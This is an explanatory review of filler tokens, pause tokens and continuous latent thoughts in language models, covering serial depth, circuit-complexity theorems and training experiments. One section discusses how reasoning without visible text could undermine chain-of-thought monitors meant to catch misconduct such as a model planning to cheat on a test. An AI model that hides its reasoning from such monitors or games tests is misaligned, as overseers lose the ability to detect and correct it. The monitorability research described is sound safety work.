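# Filler tokens and continuous thought in language models: does computation without visible text improve reasoning, and how can it be tested?

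## How a language model computes between question and answer

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It answers a question one token, or piece of text, at a time. On hard questions, most models do better if they first write out their working, known as a chain of thought (CoT). This puts intermediate results into the text, where the model can use them, and makes the model run more computation before it answers. Some researchers have tried to get the extra computation without the written working. One way is to put meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, between question and answer. Another is to train the model to take its own internal numbers as input where a word would normally go. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Coconut ("chain of continuous thought"). How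 much either approach can help depends on how information moves through a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models.

### Inside one forward pass

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each, a vector that is often several thousand numbers long. The vector at each token's position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the vectors at the same position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position alone. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so many researchers call the vector the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) popularised this view. The more common name for the vector at each position is the hidden state.

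An output layer turns the final hidden state at the last position into a probability for each possible next token. Hao and colleagues write this step as softmax(W·h), where h is that hidden state. Multiplying it by the matrix W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A forward pass is one run of the layers over the input, ending in these probabilities. The software then picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the layers again for the new position.

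A language model reuses its computation for earlier tokens when it generates a new one. At each layer, attention reads an earlier position through a key and a value, two vectors computed from that position's hidden state. The key helps determine how much weight the position gets, and the value is the information passed along. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a single forward pass over the whole prompt fills the cache and each generated token then adds one entry. A 200-token prompt therefore takes one pass that processes all 200 positions in parallel, while a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes in sequence.

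In this grid of columns and layers, attention at layer 12 reads the hidden states that came out of layer 11, in its own column and in the columns to its left. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets this out formally. Information moves up the grid and to the right, never down, so a result that first appears at layer 50 cannot be used at layer 49 or below in any column.

### What writing a word changes

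The ordinary way to calculate (7 + 5) × 4 − 9 is to find 12, then 48, then 39, with each step using the previous result. A model that must answer immediately has to do each step in higher layers than the one before. This is feasible for three steps, but three hundred would need more layers than the model has.

A model can get around this limit by writing out an intermediate result, such as "7 + 5 = 12". The last layer in one column produces the token "12", and the token's embedding then enters the first layer of the next column, where every layer can process it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) diagram this grid in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* and point out that in an ordinary transformer, written chain of thought is the only route from later layers back to earlier ones. They compare it to working memory.

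A token carries much less information than the hidden state that produced it, though. The hidden state holds thousands of numbers, while the token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 150,000, or about 17 bits. If the hidden state behind "12" also held a second candidate or some trace of how uncertain the result was, the token doesn't include it. Later positions can still read that information through the KV cache, but only at layers above the one where it formed.

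### The four set-ups

The research compares four arrangements, which look like this for the same sum in a model with 60 layers.

| Set-up | What stands between the question and "39" | Longest path, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT answer | Nothing | 60 |
| Filler tokens | 100 dots | 60 |
| Continuous thoughts | 6 hidden states, each fed back as the next input | 7 × 60 = 420 |
| Written chain of thought | "7 + 5 = 12; 12 × 4 = 48; 48 − 9 = 39;" | (18 + 1) × 60 = 1,140 |

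A no-CoT answer is one the model must give at once. With a released model, experimenters use the prompt to tell it not to write out any working. Hao and colleagues instead trained a separate model on only questions and answers. The choice of method affects how to interpret a comparison, because separately trained models differ in their weights as well as in how long they compute.

Filler tokens, such as dots, are the same for every question and carry no information about it. They have to come after the question, because columns to the left of the question have no access to it. Each dot's column can then compute something from the question's hidden states, and the column that produces the answer can use the results. The hidden states above the dots may therefore hold a good deal of information that the text doesn't show. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen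 and colleagues, 2023) used filler to test written reasoning. It replaced a model's CoT with "..." tokens, up to the length of the longest of 100 sampled chains for the question. A rise in accuracy would have meant that the model was doing useful work that its text did not reveal. Accuracy did not rise, but the test used a 2023 model, and newer models need their own tests.

With continuous thoughts, the software doesn't choose a word, but takes the final hidden state from the top of the last column and puts it in at the bottom of the next, where an embedding would normally go. It repeats this a set number of times before the model returns to ordinary text. The first thought won't necessarily encode 12, or the second 48. Hao and colleagues stress that their objective trains thoughts to help predict the text that follows, not to encode the written steps they replaced.

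In the written case, the model produces the three equations token by token, then the answer. The total in the table is 18 tokens, with each number and sign counted as one.

### Width and depth

The last column of the table gives the serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of layer steps in which each step depends on the result of the one before. For a no-CoT answer, it is 60.

Adding 100 filler dots gives the model 100 more columns of computation, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps. Each step in a chain has to go up one layer, whichever column it lands in, so the chain reaches the top after 60 steps. The extra columns only add width, meaning more work at the same depth. This is true whether the dots are in the prompt or the model generates them one at a time. Generating them takes 100 more passes, but each pass outputs a dot that was certain beforehand, which carries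 no result back to the bottom layer for the next pass to use.

Feeding a hidden state back into the model adds depth, because computation starts again at the first layer with the earlier result as input. The first pass over the question produces thought 1, five more passes produce thoughts 2 to 6, and a last pass turns thought 6 into an answer. That makes seven passes of 60 layers, or 420 layers in total. Written reasoning with m tokens similarly gives (m + 1) × 60 layers, but each result must be reduced to a single token before it returns to the first layer. The 1,140 layers in the table are an upper limit that the model will not come near in practice, because many tokens serve only to make the text read properly. For example, the "=" after "7 + 5" advances the calculation very little.

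Which kind of addition helps depends on the question. Suppose the task is to find the two numbers out of twenty that add up to 100. There are 190 pairs, and each can be checked independently, so the checks can be spread across a hundred extra columns. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) argue that filler suits work that splits into parallel parts like this, but not reasoning in which later steps depend on earlier results. Our chained sum is of the second kind. Filler cannot make the chain longer, but it might still help if the three steps already fit into 60 layers and the model only lacks room to carry them out.

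Counting layers is a rough measure, because it is not obvious what should count as a layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, therefore break the network down into elementary operations on one or two numbers and count the longest path through those. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

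depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state, S the number of tokens in the input, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For 60 layers, a hidden state of 8,192 numbers and a question of 200 tokens, the formula gives 60 × (52 + 8 + 17) = 4,620. A hundred filler tokens raise S to 300 and the result to 4,680, because attention has more numbers to add up. This increase grows only with the logarithm of the length. Six continuous thoughts multiply the depth by seven, to 32,340. These results agree with the rough count. For comparison, Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source model with written CoT above 17,000.

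Both groups count only the opaque stretches of computation, those between one point that people can read and the next. On this measure, a model with written CoT scores no higher than a single forward pass, however long it writes, because each pass produces a readable token. A Coconut-style model scores the full product of the depth of one pass and the number of passes. This higher score assumes, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, that nobody can read a continuous thought. If some method could reliably turn each thought into words, each opaque stretch would shrink to one pass.

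### Does it help, and can anyone tell what happened?

Two questions follow from all this. Does the extra computation improve answers? And can an outsider tell what the model computed?

Computation without visible text has become a pressing concern because developers have begun to oversee models by reading their reasoning. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor is an automated system that reads what a model writes before it acts and flags signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other institutions, give two reasons why this may work. A model may tend to think out loud, though training could remove that habit. Or it may have to think out loud, because the task needs more steps in a row than its layers provide. The second reason is much stronger, but silent computation could undermine it. Filler tokens could let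 a 60-layer model do more computation, though still through at most 60 layers in a row. Continuous thoughts remove that limit, and Korbak and colleagues warn that models built this way might not need to put any of their thinking into words.

The worry now extends to commercial systems. Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. They think a deeper architecture may be partly responsible, but the public evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

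An account of a model's reasoning is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what they are looking for better than a baseline guess would. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence for one does not establish the other. They gave a jury of three language models some program code, another model's security analysis of it and the reference answer. The jury's grade for the analysis agreed with the human label in 42% of cases, while always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. In one case the jury unanimously accepted a technically wrong explanation of a memory overflow. Disrupting an internal direction linked to the stated reasoning changed 15 of the analysing model's 59 verdicts, compared with 5 to 11 for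 random directions. This is only modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the computation, so the study illustrates the distinction but does not prove that a monitor can fail when the account is fully faithful.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less faithful. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to write shorter reasoning. They scored faithfulness by how much the text helped another model predict the trained model's answers to related questions, and the score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. Monitors mostly kept their ability to detect when a hint had swayed an answer. Much of the drop in faithfulness occurred because the models answered less consistently, which no explanation could have offset. The score therefore measures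 faithfulness in a looser sense than whether the text matches the internal computation.

The distinction matters more for the silent set-ups. A row of dots gives a monitor nothing to read, and Pfau and colleagues call it a limiting case of unfaithfulness. With continuous thoughts, any text has to come from an outside method that decodes words or steps from the hidden states. If such a method prints "12, 48" for our sum, a monitor could reasonably take that as a hint that the model is doing arithmetic. But the printout doesn't show that the model used those two numbers to reach 39, since anyone who can do the sum would have printed the same thing.

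## What theory says extra positions and fed-back states can compute

The number of layers limits how long a chain of steps can get. To work out which problems need a long chain, complexity theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, an older and better understood model of computation.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that turns a string of bits into one output bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds roughly to running time if gates at the same level all work at once. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each length n, and look at how size and depth grow with n.

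AC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input length n grows, and whose number of gates grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of n. The gates are AND, OR and NOT, and an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a set number of their inputs are 1. Threshold gates let a circuit count, so TC0 contains parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, which is provably not in AC0.

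Directed graph reachability probably lies outside TC0. The problem is to decide, from a list of one-way links between n nodes, whether any route leads from one given node to another. A route can have up to n − 1 links, and nobody knows how to check for one at a fixed depth. Most complexity theorists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it. They believe the same about evaluating nested formulas of unlimited length, such as our chained sum if it keeps growing, and that is also unproven.

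A transformer with a fixed number of layers stays inside TC0 if its numbers have about log n bits each. The demanding part of a layer is attention, which adds up numbers from as many as n positions. Threshold gates can do that at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers also has a fixed depth. Pfau and colleagues point out that filler doesn't change this. With n³ dots, the circuit has to handle n + n³ positions, so it is much larger, but its size is still polynomial in n and its depth doesn't change. If reachability is outside TC0, no polynomial number of dots will let a fixed-depth transformer solve it for graphs of every size.

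### What filler can add within TC0

Filler may still help with problems inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues describe these problems in terms of logical formulas, using the fact that TC0 contains exactly the problems expressible with the quantifiers "there is", "for all" and "for most". The quantifier depth of a formula is the number of quantifiers nested inside one another. Their main example is 3SUM, which asks whether any three inputs add up to zero:

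∃i ∃j ∃k: xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod 10), with i, j and k all different

Each input is a short string of digits, added digit by digit without carrying. The formula has quantifier depth three. In general, nᵏ filler tokens are enough for quantifier depth k, because the model can use one token for each combination of values of the k variables and check them all in parallel.

3SUM needs fewer than n³ dots, because attention can do part of the search. Take the inputs A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. Six dots can each compute the sum of one pair: 11, 74, 28, 83, 37 and 90. In the next layer, each dot attends to the inputs and checks whether a third one completes its sum to 00. For C + D = 90, B = 10 does. The position that produces the answer then attends to the dots and outputs "True" if any of them has a match. Twenty inputs would need 190 dots but the same number of layers.

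The argument that a model *needs* the dots is weaker. One layer of attention makes about n² comparisons, while the number of triples grows like n³, so a transformer without filler should run out of capacity at some length. Pfau and colleagues call this a heuristic. They also mention a rough calculation from earlier work, by which a transformer with only 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM on up to 10,000 inputs without filler. They consider that figure unrealistic because a model also has to learn the solution, but it means the theory can't predict the length at which a real model will start to fail. The positive argument also had a gap. The model has to work out from each dot's position which combination that dot handles, which involves taking remainders, and it was unclear whether standard ways of encoding position allow this in general.

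### Exact results on padding and pause tokens

Pfau and colleagues left open whether filler lets a transformer compute everything in TC0 or only part of it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that it lets a transformer compute everything in TC0. Their construction uses one blank token for each possible assignment of values to a formula's variables. If the formula has three variables, i, j and k, and the input has ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, there are 1,000 blanks, and blank 347 stands for i = 3, j = 4, k = 7. Each layer evaluates one level of the formula. To evaluate "there is a k such that ...", a blank attends to the ten blanks that share its i and j and averages their values, with true as 1 and false as 0. If the average is above 1/20, at least one of them is true.

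*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) instead builds a copy of the circuit inside the transformer. Each pause token stands for a gate or a wire, and the position encodings hold the wiring diagram. Two transformer layers compute one level of the circuit. The first copies gate outputs onto the wires, and the second combines them at the next gates.

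These theorems apply to idealised transformers and differ in their assumptions about precision (the number of bits in each stored number), width (the length of the hidden state) and uniformity (restrictions on how the model may change with input length). Without a uniformity rule, a designer could hard-code one answer for every length and so "solve" problems that no computer program can solve. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, worked out which of these assumptions matter.

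| Result | Precision | Width | Uniformity | Class reached with polynomial filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | about log n bits | fixed | the same weights for every length | TC0 |
| London and Kanade | fixed | about log n | a program with very little memory generates the weights, or no rule | AC0 |
| London and Kanade | about log n bits | about log n | as above | TC0 |
| Svete and colleagues | fixed | log n or more | a program with very little memory generates the weights | AC0 |
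| Svete and colleagues | log n bits or more | any | as above | TC0 |

According to Svete and colleagues, precision and depth determine what a model can compute, while width and the exact type of attention make no difference once each position has enough bits to tell n positions apart. This suggests that Merrill and Sabharwal's result does not depend on its idealised attention, which uses only the top-scoring positions and weights them equally. Ordinary softmax attention can approximate this at any one length, but a fixed approximation breaks down as inputs get longer. Svete and colleagues avoid this by letting the sharpness of the softmax depend on the input length.

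None of this proves that filler adds anything, because a transformer without filler might already reach the same class. London and Kanade ruled that out only for fixed precision, where a transformer without pause tokens computes a strictly smaller set of functions. Their proof for polynomially many pause tokens has no uniformity rule. Their proof with the rule compares models of the same fixed depth and requires the number of pause tokens to grow faster than any polynomial. For log-precision transformers the question is open, because proving that a problem is hard for TC0 circuits is a long-standing unsolved problem. London and Kanade also proved that, at fixed precision, a transformer with any given number of layers can solve fewer problems than one with some larger number, even if both get polynomially many pause tokens.

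A polynomial amount of filler can also be very large. In the general construction, a formula with three variables over a 200-token question needs 200³, or 8 million, filler tokens. A few hundred are enough for something like 3SUM on twenty inputs, but too few for most of the computations the theorems cover.

### One vector for the whole frontier

Feeding hidden states back can take a model beyond TC0, but only if the number of continuous thoughts grows with the length of the input, because a fixed number of thoughts still gives a fixed depth.

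Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can solve a graph reachability problem with D continuous thoughts, where D is the diameter of the graph, the largest number of links on a shortest route between two connected nodes. The prompt lists the links of a directed graph, then two candidate nodes and a starting node, and the model has to pick the one candidate that can be reached from the start.

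Consider a graph with seven nodes and these links:

A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E, E→F, G→F

The model starts at A and must choose between F and G. The graph's diameter is 3, the length of the route A→C→E→F. In the construction, every node has its own direction in the hidden state, at right angles to all the others, so we can write a thought as seven numbers, one per node.

| Step | Nodes held | Vector over (A, B, C, D, E, F, G) |
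|---|---|---|
| Start | A | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Thought 1 | A, B, C | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Thought 2 | A, B, C, D, E | (0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0, 0) |
| Thought 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | (0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0) |

After c steps, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of all nodes within c links of the start, scaled to length 1:

thought c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over the nodes v in V_c

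Here V_c is the set of nodes within c links and u_v is the embedding of node v. Zhu and colleagues call such a sum a superposition.

Before thought 1 becomes thought 2, the first layer has already copied the start and end node of each link onto that link's marker token. In the second layer, thought 1 attends strongly to every link that starts at A, B or C, and adds the end nodes to itself. This adds D twice, through B and through C, and E once. The feed-forward part then removes weak noise and gives every remaining node the same weight. After thought 3, the vector has a component for F and none for G, so the model answers F. The link G→F doesn't add G, because it points the wrong way.

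A written chain of thought can name only one node at a time. After A, the model has to write B or C, and if it picks B, it reaches a dead end at D and has to go back. The best result that Zhu and colleagues know of for a fixed-depth transformer with written reasoning takes O(n²) steps, meaning at most some constant times n². *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) shows how a bound like this can arise, using a procedure in an abstract model of a language model with limited attention. For each node it visits, the procedure writes about n tokens to record which nodes it has seen and which are waiting to be visited. With up to n visits, that makes about n² tokens, or around 49 for our graph, compared with three continuous thoughts.

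However, both numbers are upper bounds. Each comes from a method that works, but a faster one may exist. Nobody has shown that written reasoning needs n² steps, or even more than D steps, and Zhu and colleagues list a lower bound as future work. The result therefore doesn't prove that continuous thoughts can do something written reasoning can't match.

The number of steps also doesn't measure how much information each step carries. In our example, a thought can represent any of 2⁷ = 128 sets of nodes, while a written token names one node out of seven. To achieve this, the theorem requires a hidden state whose length grows in proportion to the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 150,000, that is far longer than the 8,192 numbers in our example model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a shorter hidden state could work if the directions were only nearly perpendicular, but their theorem doesn't cover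 that case.

### Why training might produce a superposition

Coconut's training data shows only one correct route per graph, so it isn't obvious why a model would learn to keep several. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, offer an explanation based on a single number, μ, which measures how strongly a thought attends to links that start at nodes it already holds. In their simplified model, the weight of node v in the next thought is

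β_v = λ_v + μ × (sum of λ_u over all links u→v)

where λ is a node's weight in the current thought. If μ is zero, the search never expands. If it is very large, nodes with many incoming links crowd out the rest. In our graph, D has two links coming from thought 1 and E has only one, so a large μ favours D, even though the way to F goes through E.

During training, μ changes at a rate proportional to

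d* − F(μ)

Here d* is the number of links from the current set of nodes into the correct next node, and F(μ) is the average of that number over the model's own predictions. Suppose the training example shows A→C→E→F and the model is producing thought 2. The correct next node is E, so d* = 1. As μ grows, the predictions shift towards D, and F(μ) rises towards 2. Training stops increasing μ once F(μ) reaches 1. For a model trained only on this graph, with the node names shuffled, solving the equation gives μ ≈ 1.15. All five reachable nodes then have positive weight, and D has twice the weight of E.

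μ grows without limit if the correct node has the most incoming links, or if training instead rewards the model for predicting any reachable node. Zhu and colleagues argue that a bounded μ helps the model retain several possible routes. A bounded μ may not be necessary for good answers, though, because in *Reasoning by Superposition* a model with similar breadth-first training did about as well as one trained on single routes. The analysis of μ also assumes that the first layer already copies the links correctly and that all earlier thoughts are right, and it replaces softmax attention with a simpler linear version.

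### Parallel work against random sampling

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares the two approaches on more than one problem by treating each task as a network of operations, some of which depend on the results of others. A model with written reasoning can work through the network one operation at a time, so the number of steps it needs grows with the number of operations. A model that feeds back hidden states can do all the operations at one level together, so the number of passes it needs grows only with the number of levels. For instance, combining 16 values two at a time takes 15 operations, which can be arranged in four levels.

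This leads to a conditional separation between continuous and written reasoning. The class TCᵏ is defined like TC0, except that circuit depth may grow as (log n)ᵏ, where n is the input length. Xu and Sato prove that about (log n)ᵏ continuous thoughts give a model exactly the power of TCᵏ, while the same number of written tokens keeps it within TCᵏ⁻¹. If those two classes differ, as most theorists expect, continuous thoughts solve more problems in the same number of steps. The result again allows the hidden state to grow polynomially with the input length, and allows a different model for each length. Written reasoning can catch up by using more steps, since a polynomial number of them is enough to solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

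Looped transformers get the same result in Xu and Sato's comparison. They run a block of layers repeatedly over all positions instead of passing on one hidden state at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown that a looped transformer with polynomial padding reaches TCᵏ, and that about log n loops are enough for reachability. On a graph that is one long line of nodes, D is close to n, so looping takes far fewer rounds than the superposition method.

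Written reasoning has a theoretical advantage over continuous thought in approximate counting. Some counting problems are too hard to solve exactly, but random trials give good estimates. One example is counting the ways to satisfy a logical formula made of AND-clauses joined by OR, which has an efficient randomised method but no known efficient deterministic one. A model can run such trials by sampling its written tokens, whereas continuous thoughts, as Xu and Sato define them, involve no chance until the model outputs a token. They show that written reasoning can therefore approximate some quantities that continuous thoughts can't, provided that randomised methods really are more powerful for this kind of counting. The proof depends on this difference in randomness, so it does not apply to a model that adds noise to its hidden states.

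Xu and Sato also trained small models. On graph connectivity with problem size 32, a looped transformer reached 99.0% accuracy with six loops, while written reasoning reached 88.2% with 32 steps and 100% with 64. They used looped transformers because they found them easier to train than Coconut, so the experiment provides little evidence about Coconut.

### From possible weights to trained models

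Most of these theorems show that some setting of the weights would solve a problem, but training may not find that setting. In their own experiment, London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits, which a two-layer threshold circuit can do. When the only training signal was the final answer, no model beat chance at any length, with or without pause tokens.

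The models learned only when London and Kanade added hints. They trained the model to output, at each pause token, whether the string contained at least a certain number of 1s, which is what the first layer of the circuit would compute. With hints, the pause-token model did best, while the accuracy of the model without pause tokens fell to chance by the time strings reached 100 bits. That model needed different hints because most of its positions can't attend to the whole string, so part of the gap may come from the hints rather than the extra positions.

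*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) points out that continuous thoughts are also difficult to train, because corrections must pass back through every thought in the chain, and each added thought makes the chain deeper. Its method uses the final answer as the only training target and starts with easier graphs, whereas Coconut's training relies on written solutions.

The upper limits apply more directly to trained models because they hold for every setting of the weights. If reachability lies outside TC0, no training method will produce a fixed-depth transformer that solves it for graphs of every size with polynomially many dots. But this doesn't rule out success on small graphs. A released model may well handle a seven-node graph in a single forward pass, and we can't tell from the theory whether adding dots would make it more accurate.

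## Experiments that train models to use filler tokens

Researchers have tested whether models can learn to use filler tokens by comparing models trained with and without them. The early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, used small models, and their clearest success was on 3SUM.

### Learning 3SUM with dots

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on 10 million 3SUM problems. Half of the training examples had dots between the inputs and the answer. The other half had a written chain of thought that listed the sum of every pair of inputs in a fixed order. A comparison model trained on only the problems and answers scored lower. A lack of training is unlikely to explain the difference, because the comparison model was trained for 25 passes through the data and the filler model for five.

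With six inputs of three digits each, models learned the task with or without dots, but the accuracy gap between the two widened as the number of inputs grew. At twelve inputs, the model scored 100% when it used dots or wrote out the pair sums. Without filler, it scored 66%, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. Adding digits to each input also widened the gap. With ten inputs, a gap appeared at three digits each, but with eight inputs it appeared only at six.

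The filler model was trained on pair sums, which gave it an advantage besides the dots. In the tests with extra digits, Pfau and colleagues therefore also trained the comparison model on some written reasoning, though of a different kind, and the gap remained. They also added position information to the sequences to make the task easier, so the result doesn't show whether standard position encodings are enough.

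To check that the hidden states above the dots held useful results, they froze most of a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. On problems with 14 inputs, accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% at 60% of the original 184. This fits the expected procedure, since 14 inputs form 91 pairs and the model had about two dots for each. As a control, they repeated the test on problems with ten one-digit inputs, which a model can solve without filler. The retrained model got a perfect score with only 2% of the dots, so retraining the last layer doesn't by itself make extra dots look useful.

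In their other task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts how many pairs of inputs add up to zero. A transformer can normally do this in one pass, but here a hidden offset shifts every digit, and only the last token of the question shows which of ten sets of offsets applies. The computation at the input positions can't use that token because it comes after them. In the best of five runs, accuracy was 95.1% with written reasoning, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. However, the filler consisted of the shifted inputs repeated with dots between them, so it differed from question to question and wasn't filler in the strict sense.

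### Why step-by-step examples don't teach it

When Pfau and colleagues removed the written pair sums from the training data and left only examples with dots, the model did not learn 3SUM. Its accuracy on problems with 14 inputs stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. The only guidance was a single "True" or "False" at the end, which did not show the model what to compute at each dot.

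They then tried more natural written solutions, which skip a triple as soon as it fails. The chain adds up a triple's first digits and goes on to the second digits only if the first sum ends in 0. With A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, the triple A, B and C passes the first check (1 + 7 + 2 = 10) but fails the second (5 + 5 + 2 = 12), so the chain moves on to B, C and D, which pass both. If A were 35, the chain would start with B, C and D. The content at each position in the chain therefore depends on earlier results. With dots, results can only move up through the model's four layers, which are too few for a long chain of this kind.

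In the list of pair sums, by contrast, the third position always holds A + D, whatever the other sums are. A model that has learned to compute A + D from the inputs at that position can still do so when a dot replaces the written sum.

The step-by-step solutions failed to teach models to use filler in eight of nine runs. The model from the remaining run scored above 95% on ten inputs, but it still reached 93.0% with a tenth of the filler dots, so it probably made little use of them.

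Success on 3SUM therefore doesn't show that ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text, teaches the same skill. People usually write solutions in which each step builds on the last, and they rarely list every pair sum in a fixed order. Pfau and colleagues left open how often problems in natural language can be split into parallel parts, and whether natural text contains enough parallel solutions for a model to learn from.

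### Pause tokens in pretraining and finetuning

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already tried filler on ordinary language tasks in *Think before you speak*. They used pause tokens, filler whose embedding the model learns in training. They pretrained their larger model, which had 1 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens of web text, then finetuned it (trained it further) on each of nine tasks.

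"Think Before You Speak" tested pause tokens in pretraining, finetuning, or both, and compared each version with a model that never saw a pause. Pause pretraining inserted pauses at random places in the text, about one for every ten tokens, and didn't train the model to predict them. Pause finetuning put 10 or 50 pauses after each question and kept them there at test time.

| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in finetuning and at test time | Result compared with no pauses at all |
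|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Better on 8 of 9 tasks |
| No | Yes | Better on about 5 tasks, by smaller amounts, and worse on GSM8K |
| Yes | No | Clearly better on 2 tasks |

With pauses in both stages, the share of exactly correct answers rose by 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage, and by 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. For each task, Goyal and colleagues reported the better result from 10 and 50 pauses, which could favour the pause models because the standard model had no such setting to vary. They also tuned the training settings for the standard model and reused them for the others, which could have the opposite effect.

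Pretraining with pauses brought little benefit when finetuning and testing had none. Goyal and colleagues conclude that on most tasks the gain from pauses came from extra computation at test time. But the comparison also removed pauses from finetuning, so they may instead have helped by changing what the model learned at that stage. Performance declined gradually when the finetuned model got fewer pauses at test time. This supports their conclusion, although a model can also do worse because its input differs from its training data.

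Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* that pauses can help through training itself. They trained a small model on one set of number sequences and then on another, with or without a pause after every number. Both versions learned the new sequences equally well, but the version without pauses forgot much more of the old ones. Its loss (a measure of prediction error) on the old sequences settled near 6, compared with 1.5 for the version with pauses.

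They then finetuned released models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on maths solutions with pauses between the steps. Average accuracy on five test sets was 1.7 to 6.3 points higher than after ordinary finetuning, although more than half of the largest gain came from one competition set. These models still wrote out their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't measure silent computation, but it does mean that a gain after pause training isn't proof of extra computation at test time.

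### Memory blocks

Pretraining a model from scratch is expensive, so researchers later looked for ways to teach existing models to use extra tokens. In *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning*, Aichberger and Hochreiter (2026) did this with "memory blocks", each made of two special tokens between a start marker and an end marker. The blocks count as filler because they are the same for every question. The model processes all of them in one forward pass.

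Their training has two stages. In the first, the model gets one block for each step of a written solution and has to predict the next step after each block. For our sum, (7 + 5) × 4 − 9, it would have to produce "12 × 4 = 48" after block 1, "48 − 9 = 39" after block 2 and the answer after block 3. It can't see any other written step, so it has to work out 7 + 5 = 12 without writing it down. In the second stage, every question gets eight blocks, and the model has to give the final answer after each one.

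Aichberger and Hochreiter trained three models on 386,000 school maths problems and tested them on GSM8K. The comparison models learned either to answer directly or to write out their reasoning first.

| Model | Direct answer | Memory blocks | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 15.4% | 33.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23.9% | 42.1% | 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.2% | 48.8% | 66.9% |

These gains are far larger than the one point that Goyal and colleagues found on the same test, and they required no pause pretraining. The model with memory blocks began its answer as quickly as the direct-answer model, while the model with written reasoning took about 27 times as long. About four fifths of the training problems have three steps or fewer, so the model may well be able to solve them within the layers of a single pass.

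As with 3SUM, the model learned better with guidance on the intermediate steps. When it was trained with the second stage alone, where the only target is the final answer, accuracy levelled off well below that of the full method. Accuracy was also much lower when blocks replaced the written steps gradually, as continuous thoughts do in Coconut's training. Aichberger and Hochreiter suggest that during gradual replacement the model can copy what it needs from the remaining written steps, so training does little to make it use the blocks.

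But the comparison with the direct-answer model doesn't show how much of the gain comes from having the blocks at test time. That model never saw a written step in training, so it lacked the step-by-step guidance as well as the blocks. A better comparison would be a model that received the same guidance but had no blocks at test time. If the extra positions produced most of the gain, we might expect accuracy to rise as they were added, but after the second stage the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy stayed near 43% over a wide range of block numbers and sizes. Later blocks did have some effect, correcting slightly more answers than they spoiled.

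### Tokens that the model chooses

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) gave models a vocabulary of 64 new tokens with no initial meaning. Before answering, the model writes up to 128 of these tokens in an order it chooses. The researchers call this sequence an abstract chain of thought.

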